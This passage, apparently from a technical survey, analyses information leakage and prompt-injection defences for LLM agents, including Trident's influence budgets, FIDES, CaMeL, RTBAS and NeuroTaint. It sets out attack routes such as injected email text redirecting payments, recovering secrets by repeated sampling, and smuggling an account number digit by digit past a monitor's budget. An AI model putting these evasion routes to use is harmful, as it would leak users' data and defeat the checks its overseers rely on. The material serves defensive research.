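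*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes a similar test, in which models wrote stories while keeping a word secret. Given two stories, a guesser picked the one written with a particular secret up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the models were told to avoid any theme connected with the word, the guesser's accuracy fell below 50% for most of them. A score below 50% doesn't mean the secret was safer, because a guesser who is reliably wrong can reverse every guess.

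### Repeated questions

Sampling noise might seem to protect a secret, since the stranger with the parcel can't be sure what one reply means. But the stranger can ask again. Suppose each reply is a fresh draw with the same mailbox in context. The probability of "a" is 0.9 if the user is away and 0.2 if not, and the stranger starts with even odds. After three replies, the best strategy is to guess "away" if at least two of them are "a". This is right with probability

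$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.729 + 0.243) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.384 + 0.512) = 0.934$$

| Replies | Chance of guessing correctly | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 0.77 bits |
| 3 | 93.4% | 0.90 bits |
| 5 | 96.7% | 0.95 bits |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.99 bits |

Noise protects the secret for longer when the two probabilities are close. An observer needs about 2.7 million replies to tell 0.500 from 0.501 with 95% reliability, so limiting the number of questions would help protect the secret in that case.

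Repeated sampling can also reveal a secret number that a model never outputs. If a model picks numbers from 00 to 99 at random but always skips the secret one, a single sample raises an attacker's chance of guessing the secret from 1 in 100 to 1 in 99, a leak of 0.014 bits. After 500 samples the attacker can guess correctly about 75% of the time, and after 1,000 the missing number is almost certainly the secret.

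Fairoze and colleagues found behaviour of this kind, which they call suppression. The models that avoided the protected number most generally leaked most, though this relationship came mainly from the gap between leaky and resistant models. When the context contained several numbers, decoders could recover only the protected one. Stronger confidentiality instructions could also increase the leakage. On Opus, the decoder's accuracy per digit rose from 5% with a terse instruction to 64% with a long one, compared with 10% for chance.

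Lowering the temperature can increase or decrease the leakage. At temperature zero, the parcel model always answers "a" for an absent user and "b" for one at home, so a single reply leaks the full bit. If the probabilities of "a" were instead 0.9 and 0.6, the model would answer "a" in both cases at temperature zero and leak nothing.

### The attacker's choice of prompt

So far the stranger has asked one fixed question, but another question might leak nothing or leak the whole bit. If $C_p$ is the channel for prompt $p$, the relevant quantity is

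$$\max_p \; \log_2 \sum_y \max_x C_p(x,y)$$

Mestel proves that an attacker can't increase the capacity by choosing among inputs at random. The result also covers conversations, where the attacker's input is a complete strategy for choosing each message based on the replies so far.

Testing can't establish this maximum. In the experiments with hidden numbers, prompts that asked for numbers of the same length leaked the most, while open-ended writing tasks leaked almost nothing. An auditor who tried only the writing tasks would have concluded that the models were safe.

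A result for ordinary programs seems to help. In *Probabilistic Point-to-Point Information Leakage*, Chothia, Kawamoto and colleagues show that if a program takes inputs from a finite range, analysing it with uniformly random inputs is enough to decide whether any strategy for choosing inputs causes a leak. Every input then has some chance of occurring, so if any input leaks, the overall leakage is above zero.

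That leakage may be far too small to detect by sampling, though. If one prompt in a million reveals the secret and the rest reveal nothing, a million random prompts will miss it 37% of the time. There are $10^{40}$ prompts of just eight tokens. Testing 10,000 randomly chosen prompts without finding a leak shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts chosen the same way would leak, but attackers don't choose their prompts that way.

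### Combining replies

An assistant answers many people, and a designer would like to add up the leakage of the separate replies. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, collect the classical results for two channels:

- If the channels have separate secrets, their min-capacities add up exactly.
- If they share a secret, the combined min-capacity is at most the sum.

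The second result is a valid upper bound on leakage, but it can be loose. For three parcel replies, the summed capacity is 2.30 bits, but the secret is only 1 bit and the replies leak 0.90 bits.

The sum rule for a shared secret applies to capacity but can fail for min-entropy leakage under a particular prior. If the user is away only 10% of the time, one parcel reply has zero min-entropy leakage. But after two replies of "a", the probability that the user is away is 69%. On average, seeing two replies raises the chance of guessing correctly from 90% to 94.5%. Kawamoto and colleagues give a similar example of two harmless runs that leak when combined.

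Both rules also require the channels to be independent once the secrets are fixed. For example, the XOR of a secret bit and a coin flip leaks nothing by itself, but it reveals the secret if the program has already published the coin flip. This is why Chothia and colleagues measure all of a program's outputs jointly.

Replies in a conversation are rarely independent, because each one becomes part of the context for the next. A sum rule still holds if the designer takes the worst case over histories. If the next reply has a min-capacity of at most $c$ bits whatever the earlier messages were, then $n$ replies together have a min-capacity of at most $nc$ bits. This rule gives the right answer in the exclusive-or example, because the second output has a capacity of 1 bit once the first is known. For a language model, the worst history is as hard to find as the worst prompt.

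Mestel shows that in a deterministic system with finitely many states, leakage grows either linearly with time or only logarithmically. A system that relays one secret bit per step leaks linearly. If the secret affects only when a system stops, $k$ steps leak about $\log_2 k$ bits. An efficient algorithm can tell the two cases apart, but Mestel leaves probabilistic systems as an open problem.

### Chains of agents

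When components run in sequence and only the first has access to the secret, later ones can't increase the leakage because they only process what the first one released. This argument doesn't apply when each component adds its own secret.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study a chain of $N$ agents. Agent $i$ has a private secret $S_i$ and receives the previous agent's output, and the secrets are independent of each other. If the mutual information between each agent's output $O_i$ and its own secret is at most $\varepsilon_i$, they prove that

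$$I(O_N; S_1,\dots,S_N) \le 2^{N-1}\varepsilon_1 + 2^{N-2}\varepsilon_2 + \dots + 2\varepsilon_{N-1} + \varepsilon_N$$

For five agents that leak at most 0.1 bits each, the limit is 3.1 bits. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that leakage grows exponentially along the chain and that the earliest agents matter most.

But the powers of two come from the proof rather than from the agents. A different order of steps gives a much smaller limit under the same assumptions. Separate the last agent's secret from the others:

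$$I(O_N; S_1,\dots,S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S_1,\dots,S_{N-1} \mid S_N)$$

The first term is at most $\varepsilon_N$. The earlier secrets can reach $O_N$ only through $O_{N-1}$, so the second term is at most $I(O_{N-1}; S_1,\dots,S_{N-1})$. Repeating the step for each earlier agent gives

$$I(O_N; S_1,\dots,S_N) \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_N$$

The limit for the five agents is therefore 0.5 bits, and no agent's leakage counts more than another's.

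The experiments don't establish exponential growth either. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri ran chains of two to five agents on medical and financial questions. With LLaMA-7B on the medical questions, the estimated mutual information rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. This estimate averages each agent's leakage about its own secret, which the theorem takes as given, rather than measuring the final output's leakage, which the theorem limits. It suggests that agents in longer chains leaked more individually.

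Training the agents with a penalty on this estimate reduced it to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five. With five agents, an adversary's success rate at inferring the secrets fell from 79% to 30%, while the success rate on harmless questions fell from 87% to 81%. The estimate is another lower bound because it comes from a neural network used to detect the dependence. A low value may partly mean that the agents learned to evade that network.

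### Bits per query

A leakage rate should also say something about how long an attack takes. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, relate the two. If each query leaks at most $I$ bits of mutual information and the attacker accepts an error rate of $\varepsilon$, their main bound on the number of queries is

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

The formula can't hold for every secret. One parcel reply leaks 0.40 bits, and three replies bring the error rate down to 6.6%, but under the formula the stranger needs at least ten. An attacker who gets a noiseless answer to a yes-or-no question needs only one query, yet the number required by the formula keeps increasing as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

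Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a version for a secret with $K$ possible values, which is sound if all the values are equally likely:

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

An attacker needs at least 28 queries to learn a four-digit balance with a 10% error rate through a channel that leaks 0.4 bits per query, and at least 274 if the channel leaks 0.04 bits per query.

Both formulas predict that doubling the leakage halves the minimum number of queries. Kaneko and Baldwin tested this on seven models with three kinds of target, including hidden system prompts. The prediction is a line with slope −1 on a graph of the logarithms of $N$ and $I$. The average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03 for attackers who adapted each query to earlier replies, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attackers who didn't. The leakage rate therefore poorly predicted how many queries the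 non-adaptive attackers needed.

The number of queries an attack needed also depended on what the service revealed. Attacks took about a thousand queries when attackers saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. Lower temperatures reduced the leakage in these tests and made attacks take longer.

Kaneko and Baldwin's fit supports the inverse relationship, but a query limit based on these measurements is not guaranteed to be safe. They estimate $I$ with methods that give lower bounds, so if the true leakage is higher, an attacker may need fewer queries than the formula predicts.

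### Unknown priors

Fairoze and colleagues drew their secret numbers uniformly at random. Real secrets, such as surnames and diagnoses, are far from uniform, and an attacker may know more about their distribution than the person running the test.

Min-capacity avoids some of this difficulty because it is the maximum leakage over all priors, and a test with equally likely secrets is a good way to bound it from below. If a decoder recovers a fraction $r$ of $k$ equally likely secrets, the column maxima sum to at least $rk$. The 82% result for four-digit numbers therefore implies a min-capacity of at least 13.0 bits, whatever distribution real numbers have. It doesn't show how often an attack on real numbers would succeed, since the decoder may do better or worse on common numbers.

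The prior still determines how much a given capacity matters. If a reply can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing correctly by at most 1.7, a random four-digit PIN remains nearly as safe as before. But if 30% of a clinic's patients have the same diagnosis, the attacker's chance of guessing a patient's diagnosis could rise from 30% to 51%.

Uneven priors also weaken some rules for combining channels. Kawamoto and colleagues bound the min-entropy leakage of two runs under a particular prior by adding the leakage of each run and a correction, the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities of a secret. If the most common surname belongs to one person in 100 and the rarest to one in 10 million, the correction is 16.6 bits. Adding min-capacities needs no such correction.

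These calculations all assume a complete list of possible secrets. No such list exists for diagnoses written in a doctor's own words, and Fairoze and colleagues leave such free-text secrets to future work. A tester can sort the diagnoses into categories and measure how well a decoder guesses the category, but this doesn't measure what the replies reveal about differences within a category.

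## Budgets in bits for answers and disclosures

Limiting the length of free text rules out few leaks, but limiting output is useful when the designer allows only a few possible replies. A model that must choose one of $n$ fixed values passes on at most $\log_2 n$ bits per reply, whatever its weights or instructions.

Suppose a quarantined model reads the plumber's email and must answer yes or no to "Is this an invoice?" The hidden line can turn a yes into a no, but it can't make the model return the stranger's account number. The software can enforce the yes-or-no format with constrained decoding, which rules out every token that would break the format before sampling the next one.

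The bound applies to integrity as well as secrecy. In the channel table for leakage, each row is a possible secret. If each row is instead a text that the attacker might write, the table shows how much that text can change the answer. This influence is at most $\log_2 n$ bits when there are $n$ possible answers. Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* (2010) measures integrity in this way. The attacker chooses the text deliberately, so there is no prior to average over, and influence depends on how many outcomes the attacker can bring about.

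FIDES can record the size of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but not a whole email. The label can have a third part, the type of the data, with types ordered from yes-or-no values to choices from a list to free text. The FIDES evaluation didn't include this exception for small answers because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so a history with 34 such answers has the same label as a history with one, although 34 bits are enough to specify a ten-digit account number. *Trident* notes that FIDES keeps no budget across answers. Garby and colleagues object that in any given run one can't tell whether a value admitted this way is the harmless exception the designer intended or a real breach.

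### Small-domain endorsement

LLMbda makes the exception explicit with a wrapper around its `endorse` construct. Written in Python style, a wrapper for sorting emails might be:

```
def bounded_endorse(value):
    domain = ["billing", "support", "general"]
    copy = endorse(value)
    if copy in domain: return copy
    return value
```

If the quarantined model returns "billing", the program gets a trusted copy and can use it as the subject of a reply. Otherwise, the program gets the original value, which is still untrusted, and any tool that requires trusted data will reject it.

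The wrapper endorses a copy of the untrusted value before checking it, and releases the copy only if it passes. The check can't come first because testing the untrusted value would make the program-counter label untrusted inside the branch, and an `endorse` there has no effect.

The list also has to be fixed in advance. If the caller could supply it, a program could get any value endorsed by supplying a list that contains only that value. For the same reason, code written by a model must have access only to the wrapper, not to `endorse` itself.

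Garby and colleagues say that one call has at most $\log_2 n$ bits of influence for a list of $n$ values, but they leave a formal proof to future work. This limit seems slightly too low, because a program can test whether the returned value is trusted. The attacker can therefore choose any of the $n$ values or none of them, which gives $n+1$ options and a limit of $\log_2(n+1)$ bits. For three categories, the limit is 2 bits instead of 1.58. The wrapper also doesn't count how often a program calls it.

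It would not help Randori pay the plumber, because account numbers and amounts don't come from a short list.

### Trident's three models

*Trident*, from November 2026, keeps a running total. It divides the agent among three language models:

- The planner chooses tool calls but never reads untrusted text.
- The data model reads untrusted text but has no tools.
- The policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request, the administrator's policy and the tool descriptions. It never sees tool results or the planner's proposals.

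Ordinary code, called the reference monitor, checks every output of all three.

The planner learns about an email by sending the data model a form. Some of the form's fields are control fields, which have a finite set of allowed values, and the planner sees the answers. The others are payloads, such as a name or a drafted reply. The monitor seals these and gives the planner only a handle, which it can pass to a tool. The monitor charges each control field to an influence budget, $\beta$:

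| Question | Charge in bits |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 |
| Which of $k$ categories | $\log_2 k$ |
| Which of $n$ candidates, or none | $\log_2(n+1)$ |
| How many, up to $N$ | $\log_2(N+1)$ |
| Extract or compose text, sealed | 0 |

For the plumber's invoice, the policy model selects a rule before any model reads the email, such as "one payment of at most 500, to an account from the vendor records". The form could then have a field for which vendor on file sent the email and extract the amount as a payload. The planner looks up the plumber's record, and the monitor fills in the account from it. The rule accepts the untrusted amount up to the cap. The stranger's account number fails the rule because it comes from the email.

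The trusted-action rule blocked this payment, and Randori could make it only by endorsing the account number in the email. Trident instead takes the number from a record the stranger can't write to, which works only for vendors already on file.

Trident avoids label creep in the planner because reading an answer doesn't make the planner's decisions untrusted. Trident uses the budget instead of a label for those decisions. Sealed values keep their labels, and the monitor checks them at each tool call.

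### Counting the attacker's choices

Suppose the planner asks three yes-or-no questions about the email and then which of eight vendors sent it, with no option for "none". The charge is

$$1 + 1 + 1 + \log_2 8 = 6 \text{ bits}$$

and there are $2^6 = 64$ possible sets of answers. The planner sees nothing else that depends on the email, so the attacker can choose among at most 64 courses of action. Allowing "none" as a ninth answer raises the charge to 6.17 bits and the number to 72.

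Trident's theorem extends this to whole runs and adds a feedback budget, $\sigma$, for signals such as a refused tool call. The attacker can produce at most $2^{\beta+\sigma}$ observable traces when the trusted inputs, the models' random draws and the user's review decisions are fixed. A trace records the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the executed calls.

The randomness has to be fixed because a sampled planner can act differently on the same email, and the theorem counts only the differences that the attacker can cause.

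The proof has two steps. First, two runs with the same charged replies have the same trace, because the planner has seen the same things in both. Second, the number of sequences of replies is limited. If the next reply has $d$ possible values, the monitor charges $c \ge \log_2 d$ bits. Suppose $r$ bits remain before the charge, and that at most $2^{r-c}$ sequences can follow each reply. The total is then at most

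$$d \cdot 2^{r-c} \;\le\; 2^{c} \cdot 2^{r-c} \;=\; 2^{r}$$

Working backwards from the end of the run gives $2^{\beta+\sigma}$ at the start. The argument holds even when later questions depend on earlier answers. If both budgets are zero, every email produces the same trace, which is noninterference for the plan. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, and it holds regardless of how well the models behave.

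The trace excludes the contents of sealed values, so two runs that differ only in the amount paid or the message sent through the same handle count as one. A stranger can therefore put any text into a sealed summary without using any of the budget.

### Charging for failures

A refusal can carry a bit, just as an answer can. Suppose the planner proposes to pay the sealed amount from the email, and the rule has a cap of 500. Whoever wrote the amount decided whether the payment would go through, and the planner learns the result. An attacker might also be able to make a query fail by getting the data model to return an invalid answer. If failures didn't count against the budget, twenty queries could carry 20 uncounted bits, enough to distinguish about a million traces. CaMeL's retry loop can leak secrets in the same way.

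The monitor therefore charges one bit of feedback for the status of any query or tool call that may depend on hidden data. It reserves the bit before it runs the hidden check and charges the same amount for success and failure, because the planner can see the remaining budget and could otherwise infer the outcome from it. When the budget runs out, the monitor returns a fixed notice without running the request.

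If the four questions above go into a single form, the form's status adds one bit and the payment's status adds another. The total is 8 bits, which allows 256 traces. The actual number is at most 130, because a failed form returns no answers.

The length of a list also counts against the bit budget. In one recorded run, the planner compared two suppliers' offers, one of which contained a false account number. It used 1 bit per offer to learn whether the goods could arrive in time and 2.8 bits to find the supplier among six past transactions. The largest amount, 6 bits, was for the number of records in the bank's reply to the payment, which depended on sealed values.

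### Results on ReplanInject

Most AgentDojo tasks don't depend on what the agent reads, so the researchers wrote ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on untrusted content that contains the injected text, so an agent can't score well by refusing to read that content. Each task has two attacker goals, and each goal comes in four styles, which makes 360 attacked runs per repetition.

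They used four models and avoided the newest ones, which resist the standard injections without help. On ReplanInject, *Trident* completed between 54% and 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

| | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed if the user approves everything | Approval requests per attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | none |
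| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | none |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | none |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 1.19 |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | 2.09 |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0.91 |

Trident did not lead with every model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% and Trident 64.4%. FIDES gained this lead on the 18 tasks in which the content decides which actions to take, where it asked for approval about twice per run.

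No attack on ReplanInject succeeded against Trident if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. Such requests appeared in 6.7% of attacked runs, among many more legitimate ones. A real user would perform somewhere between this ideal one and one who approves everything. The most effective attack designed for Trident presented the attacker's value as a correction to an action the user had asked for, and it succeeded in 10% of runs when the user approved everything.

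On AgentDojo, Trident completed 64.0% to 84.4% of tasks under attack and asked for approval about once every two runs. One attack in 909 succeeded with gpt-oss-120b, by getting the agent to visit a web page that the administrator's policy allowed. No attacks succeeded with the other models and the ideal user, but Sonnet 4.5 also resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defence.

Sealing the text caused few tasks to fail. The researchers read 48 failed runs, and only one had failed because the planner needed the sealed text. In most of the others, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, or the data model answered incorrectly.

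These results don't test the budgets, because the researchers set them too high to stop anything. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Budgets of 24 to 36 bits in total would allow between 17 million and 69 billion traces. Replaying the runs with each budget capped at 32 bits lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 4.1% to 3.1% if the user approved everything. It also lowered GPT-4.1's task completion from 54.2% to 49.0%. Task completion fell by 8 to 15 percentage points for the other models. The replay figures are estimates, because a planner shown a smaller budget might have asked different questions.

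The budget addresses a danger that the labels miss. Trident treats what the planner writes as trusted, even if the planner worked it out from untrusted answers. A planner could therefore request an account number digit by digit and write it into a payment. The monitor doesn't prompt the user about calls whose inputs are all trusted, so only the administrator's policy could block the payment. Each digit uses 3.3 bits of the budget, so a ten-digit number needs about 33. The researchers suggest setting the budgets from attack-free runs, which gives 39 to 88 bits of influence, enough for the whole number.

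### A ledger for secrets

Trident meters incoming information but not outgoing information. For example, if the assistant accepts a meeting, the sender learns that the user is free at that time. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) applies a budget to such disclosures with a mechanism called witness-verified declassification (WVD).

Software on the user's machine intercepts each outgoing message. A small local model marks the sensitive parts and proposes what to do with each: send it unchanged, make it less precise, replace it with a template, black it out or drop it. A verifier, which is ordinary code, looks up a disclosure score for each operation in a table, adds up the scores and multiplies the sum by a weight that is higher for recipients the user trusts less. It adds the result to the task's ledger if the new total stays within the budget. Otherwise, it tries less revealing variants and rejects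 the message if none both fits the budget and still serves the task.

The aim is to send the least revealing variant that is still useful. The verifier rejects proposals that leave plainly unnecessary facts intact, but it doesn't search every variant. Xie and Li train the local model with a reward for revealing less.

In the paper's example, an agent buys a flight with a budget of 4 bits. The search site gets no personal data, so it uses none of the budget. The airline needs the passenger's name, at 1.2 bits, and date of birth, at 1.4 bits, which brings the ledger to 2.6 bits. For a recipient with a weight of 2, the same data would have counted as 5.2 bits, and the verifier would have blocked sending both.

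Xie and Li distinguish two guarantees. The sum of the charges never exceeds the budget, which follows from the verifier's arithmetic and doesn't depend on any model. That the charges cover the real leakage is an empirical claim. To set the costs, they had language models guess the secret from each kind of altered message and measured

$$\log_2 \frac{\max_s \hat{P}(s \mid \text{message})}{\max_s P(s)}$$

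where $\hat{P}$ is the guesser's estimate. Each cost is an upper confidence limit on this quantity, with a target of covering 95% of messages. The costs covered 96.6% of messages for the models used to set them, but only 92.1% for two stronger models. An extra margin and a separate audit raised the second figure to 95.3%.

A better guesser could lower it again, since a trained guesser gives only a lower bound on leakage. Adding up the leakage from each part of a message also assumes that the parts are independent once the secret is fixed, except for pairs that someone has declared dependent.

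The bit counts in the flight example are placeholders, but they show how much depends on calibration. A 4-bit budget allows the recipient's chance of guessing a secret to rise by at most a factor of 16. Sending a date of birth unchanged makes the guess certain, so a calibrated bit count fits the budget only if the recipient already had at least a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the date.

On Xie and Li's own benchmark, WVD leaked an estimated 0.31 bits per task and completed 91.3% of tasks, while CaMeL leaked 0.52 bits and completed 62.3%. The leakage figures exclude data sent to services that the task requires, such as an airline. Text that the local model fails to label gets the highest charge by default. Without that rule, leakage rose to 2.18 bits and 14.3% of runs went over the budget.

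### What one bit can do

Suppose the planner asks whether the email requests payment today, and pays 5,000 if the answer is yes. The stranger controls only one bit, but that bit determines whether the planner sends the money. *Trident* acknowledges that one disclosed bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits it. An attacker who controls 20 bits does no damage if they can only be used to choose among a million harmless reference numbers.

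Bits therefore mean less for influence than they do for leakage. A leak of $k$ bits multiplies any attacker's expected gain by at most $2^k$, compared with having no channel at all. Influence has no such limit, because without it the attacker may gain nothing. The nearest equivalent compares the attack with random answers. If $h(y) \ge 0$ is the harm done when the planner receives the answers $y$, then

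$$\max_y h(y) \;\le\; \sum_y h(y) \;=\; 2^k \times \text{average harm over all } 2^k \text{ sets of answers}$$

With a single yes-or-no answer, a coin flip would send the 5,000 half the time, so the average harm from coin flips is 2,500 and the bound is the full 5,000. A small budget in bits doesn't make an agent safe if it would be dangerous with coin flips in place of answers.

A designer must therefore also decide what each value may trigger. Under the invoice rule, an answer can cause at most one payment of up to 500 to a vendor on file, whether the attacker controls one bit or thirty. The rule has to limit the number of payments as well as the size of each, because ten payments of 500 would each pass a cap on size. Trident's policies can count payments because they track earlier calls.

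When the user's instruction is "do what this email says", no such rule can separate the user's wishes from the attacker's. On the three ReplanInject tasks with this kind of instruction, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything.

Secrets need similar rules. Whether a patient has a particular disease is at most one bit if both answers are equally likely, so it fits within a 4-bit budget. Xie and Li add a rule for diagnoses, dates of birth and payment details, the fields where their bit counts were most often too low. Unless the recipient needs these details for the task, the verifier requires them to be replaced with a template or left out, however much of the budget is left.

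## Estimating which inputs influenced an output

Under the join rule, the assistant's message to the accountant counts as untrusted once the plumber's email is in the context, even though the email probably did not affect the message. A system that could identify which inputs influenced an output could keep only the labels of those inputs, which would greatly reduce label creep.

Researchers have tried several ways of detecting influence. When an input seems not to have mattered, some remove only its label, while others have the model write its answer again without that input.

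### Permissive propagation

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, have the model write the answer again. Their method, permissive propagation, has four steps:

1. The model reads the full context $C$ and writes an answer $y$.
2. For each label $L'$ below the label of the full context, the system takes only the documents labelled $L'$ or lower, and computes how probable $y$ would be in that smaller context, $C_{L'}$.
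3. It keeps the lowest labels for which $y$ remains nearly as probable.
4. It chooses one of these labels, has the model write a new answer from the smaller context, and returns that answer with the lower label.

"Nearly as probable" means that

$$\text{perplexity}(y \mid C_{L'}) - \text{perplexity}(y \mid C) \le \lambda$$

where perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the tokens of $y$ have an average probability of 0.5 in the full context, the perplexity is 2. If the average falls to 0.4 in the smaller context, the perplexity rises to 2.5, so the system accepts the smaller context only if $\lambda$ is at least 0.5.

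Searching over labels takes much less computation than searching over sets of documents. Twenty documents have over a million subsets, while two levels of secrecy and two of trust give only four labels. The search finds all the lowest acceptable labels if adding documents never makes $y$ less probable. With real models, adding documents sometimes does make $y$ less probable, so the search can miss some of these labels.

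In the plumber example, the payment call contains an account number from the email. The call would be very improbable without the email, so it stays untrusted. The message to the accountant is about as probable without the email as with it, so the model can write it again from trusted data, and it becomes trusted.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on made-up personal records, news articles and agent conversations. The method found the exact label in at least 75% of cases on every dataset, and improved on the full context's label in at least half. In the agent conversations, it gave a more permissive label than their baseline did in over 85% of cases.

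### Removing the label but keeping the text

The fourth step uses a model call even though $y$ has already passed the test, because $y$ can still reveal a secret.

Suppose the assistant answers a stranger's question with the user's calendar in context. The 20-token reply begins with "Hi" if the user is away and "Hello" if the user is at home, and the calendar affects nothing else in it. Without the calendar, the assistant would use each greeting half the time. Removing the calendar therefore halves the probability of the reply, but perplexity is an average over all 20 tokens, so it rises only from 2 to about 2.07. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the system treats the calendar as having no influence on the reply.

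If the system then sends the original reply with a public label, the stranger can tell from the first word whether the user is away, but not if the model writes the reply again without the calendar, because the greeting is then random. In experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, decoders recovered hidden numbers from replies to harmless requests, so leaks of this kind occur in commercial models.

An error in judging influence can therefore release the secret itself if the system only removes labels. In a system that also removes the data, the error mostly lowers the quality of the new answer, because the model lacked data it needed.

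### Attention-based selection in RTBAS

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies selection to every step of an agent. A screener marks the parts of the history that the next step depends on, and the system joins their labels. It then blanks out every part whose label is not at or below the join. The model uses this redacted history to choose its next tool call, which carries the joined label. If the tool's policy doesn't allow that label, the system asks the user.

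Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history and lists the relevant parts. The other uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes a new one. The agent's model drafts its next message, and a small open model reads the history and the draft. For each token in the history, the system multiplies each of the small model's attention weights on that token by how strongly the draft's probability depends on that weight, then adds up the sizes of the products. A small neural network uses these scores to classify each part of the history as relevant or not. Trained on data from 40 AgentDojo cases, it reached 81% accuracy on test data.

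On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. It didn't track one injection, which was in text labelled as the user's own. Zhong and colleagues had the system refuse suspicious calls instead of asking a user. Without attacks, this reduced task completion by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. On the Slack tasks, where agents often have to act on website content, the two versions completed only 22% and 33%, respectively.

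A second test used 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks with private data in the history. An ideal system would ask the user for permission only when a tool call needed that data.

| | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| Never ask, blank out all private data | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| RTBAS, language-model screener | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS, attention screener | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

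(The paper's written definitions of these two error rates are the wrong way round, but its discussion of the results makes clear which is which.)

When RTBAS fails to ask the user for confirmation, it has already redacted the private data, so the agent continues without it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security. However, their pseudocode appears to contain a mistake in the step that produces the agent's closing message to the user, where it computes a redacted history but passes the unredacted one to the model. Code that followed the pseudocode literally would remove the labels at that step but keep the data.

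### What the choice of context reveals

Even with correct redaction, the claim that mistakes can't harm security is too strong. The screener processes the whole history, including secrets, so its choice of what to leave out can depend on the data it removes. Permissive propagation has the same problem because it starts from an answer that the model generated with everything in context.

In the earlier example of the stranger with the parcel, suppose the calendar is secret. If the user is away, the model's first reply is "Next week would be better", which is improbable without the calendar, so it keeps its secret label and the permitted-reader rule blocks it. If the user is at home, the first reply is "Any day is fine", which is about as probable without the calendar. The model writes the same reply again from public data, and the assistant sends it. A stranger who gets a reply therefore learns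 that the user is at home, even though the model wrote that reply without seeing the calendar.

This resembles the skipped-branch leak, in which a label is public only because the secret has a certain value. With two levels of secrecy, the stranger sees either a reply or nothing, and termination-insensitive guarantees allow that leak.

With more labels, the secret can also determine which of two visible answers is given. For example, the screener could include the bank balance in the context or leave it out depending on a medical letter that only the user may read. The accountant, who may read the balance but not the letter, could tell from the answer whether the balance was included.

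If the choice of context has $k$ possible results, it leaks at most $\log_2 k$ bits. With four labels, that is 2 bits per model call, but an agent that makes ten calls could leak 20 bits, more than enough to reveal a four-digit balance. A system could count these bits against a budget, as Trident does for its planner's questions. It could also choose the context from the user's request and the labels alone, before reading any of the data, but it would lose most of the precision that the screener provides.

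Leaving data out can also cause a wrong action that looks trustworthy. Suppose the user says, "Pay the plumber 125 unless he has cancelled the job," and the screener wrongly leaves out the cancellation email. The model then makes the payment, which carries a trusted label because the model's input contained only trusted text.

### Auditing a finished run with NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (April 2026) introduced NeuroTaint, which looks for influence after the agent has finished. The paper distinguishes flows that carry content from flows that only affect a decision. Content may be completely reworded as it flows, for example when a web page tells a research agent to include a patient's medical details in its memo. An example of the second kind is a poisoned search result that tells an agent to submit its findings to an outside server. The agent may then call a different tool without copying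 any of the search result's text.

NeuroTaint first builds a graph from the agent's log. The graph records where each piece of data came from, which tools handled it and whether the agent stored it. These records survive between sessions, so the auditor can connect a report written on Thursday to a document that the agent saved on Monday. For each sensitive tool call, NeuroTaint then runs up to two tests:

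- It compares the call's arguments with the earlier sources, using both shared words and similarity of meaning.
- If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call with the source removed or replaced by neutral text.

The test set, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows (its recall), and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real (its precision). If 260 of the scenarios contain a flow, NeuroTaint missed about 17 flows and raised about 21 false alarms, compared with 94 false alarms for FIDES.

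The comparison is less convincing for missed flows. *Ghost in the Agent* gives FIDES an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.522, and says FIDES misses the redirected tool call because it follows known paths between tools. But the join rule would flag that call, because the untrusted search result is already in the history, so the version of FIDES tested seems to have lacked that rule.

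The test that removes a source can also fail when two sources contain the same content. If two web pages both give the stranger's account number, removing only one leaves the payment unchanged, so neither page appears to have caused it. NeuroTaint works from finished logs, so it can explain a payment only after it's too late to stop it.

### Geometric information flow

The methods described so far classify each input as having influenced the output or not. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns each input a number of bits, called its geometric information flow.

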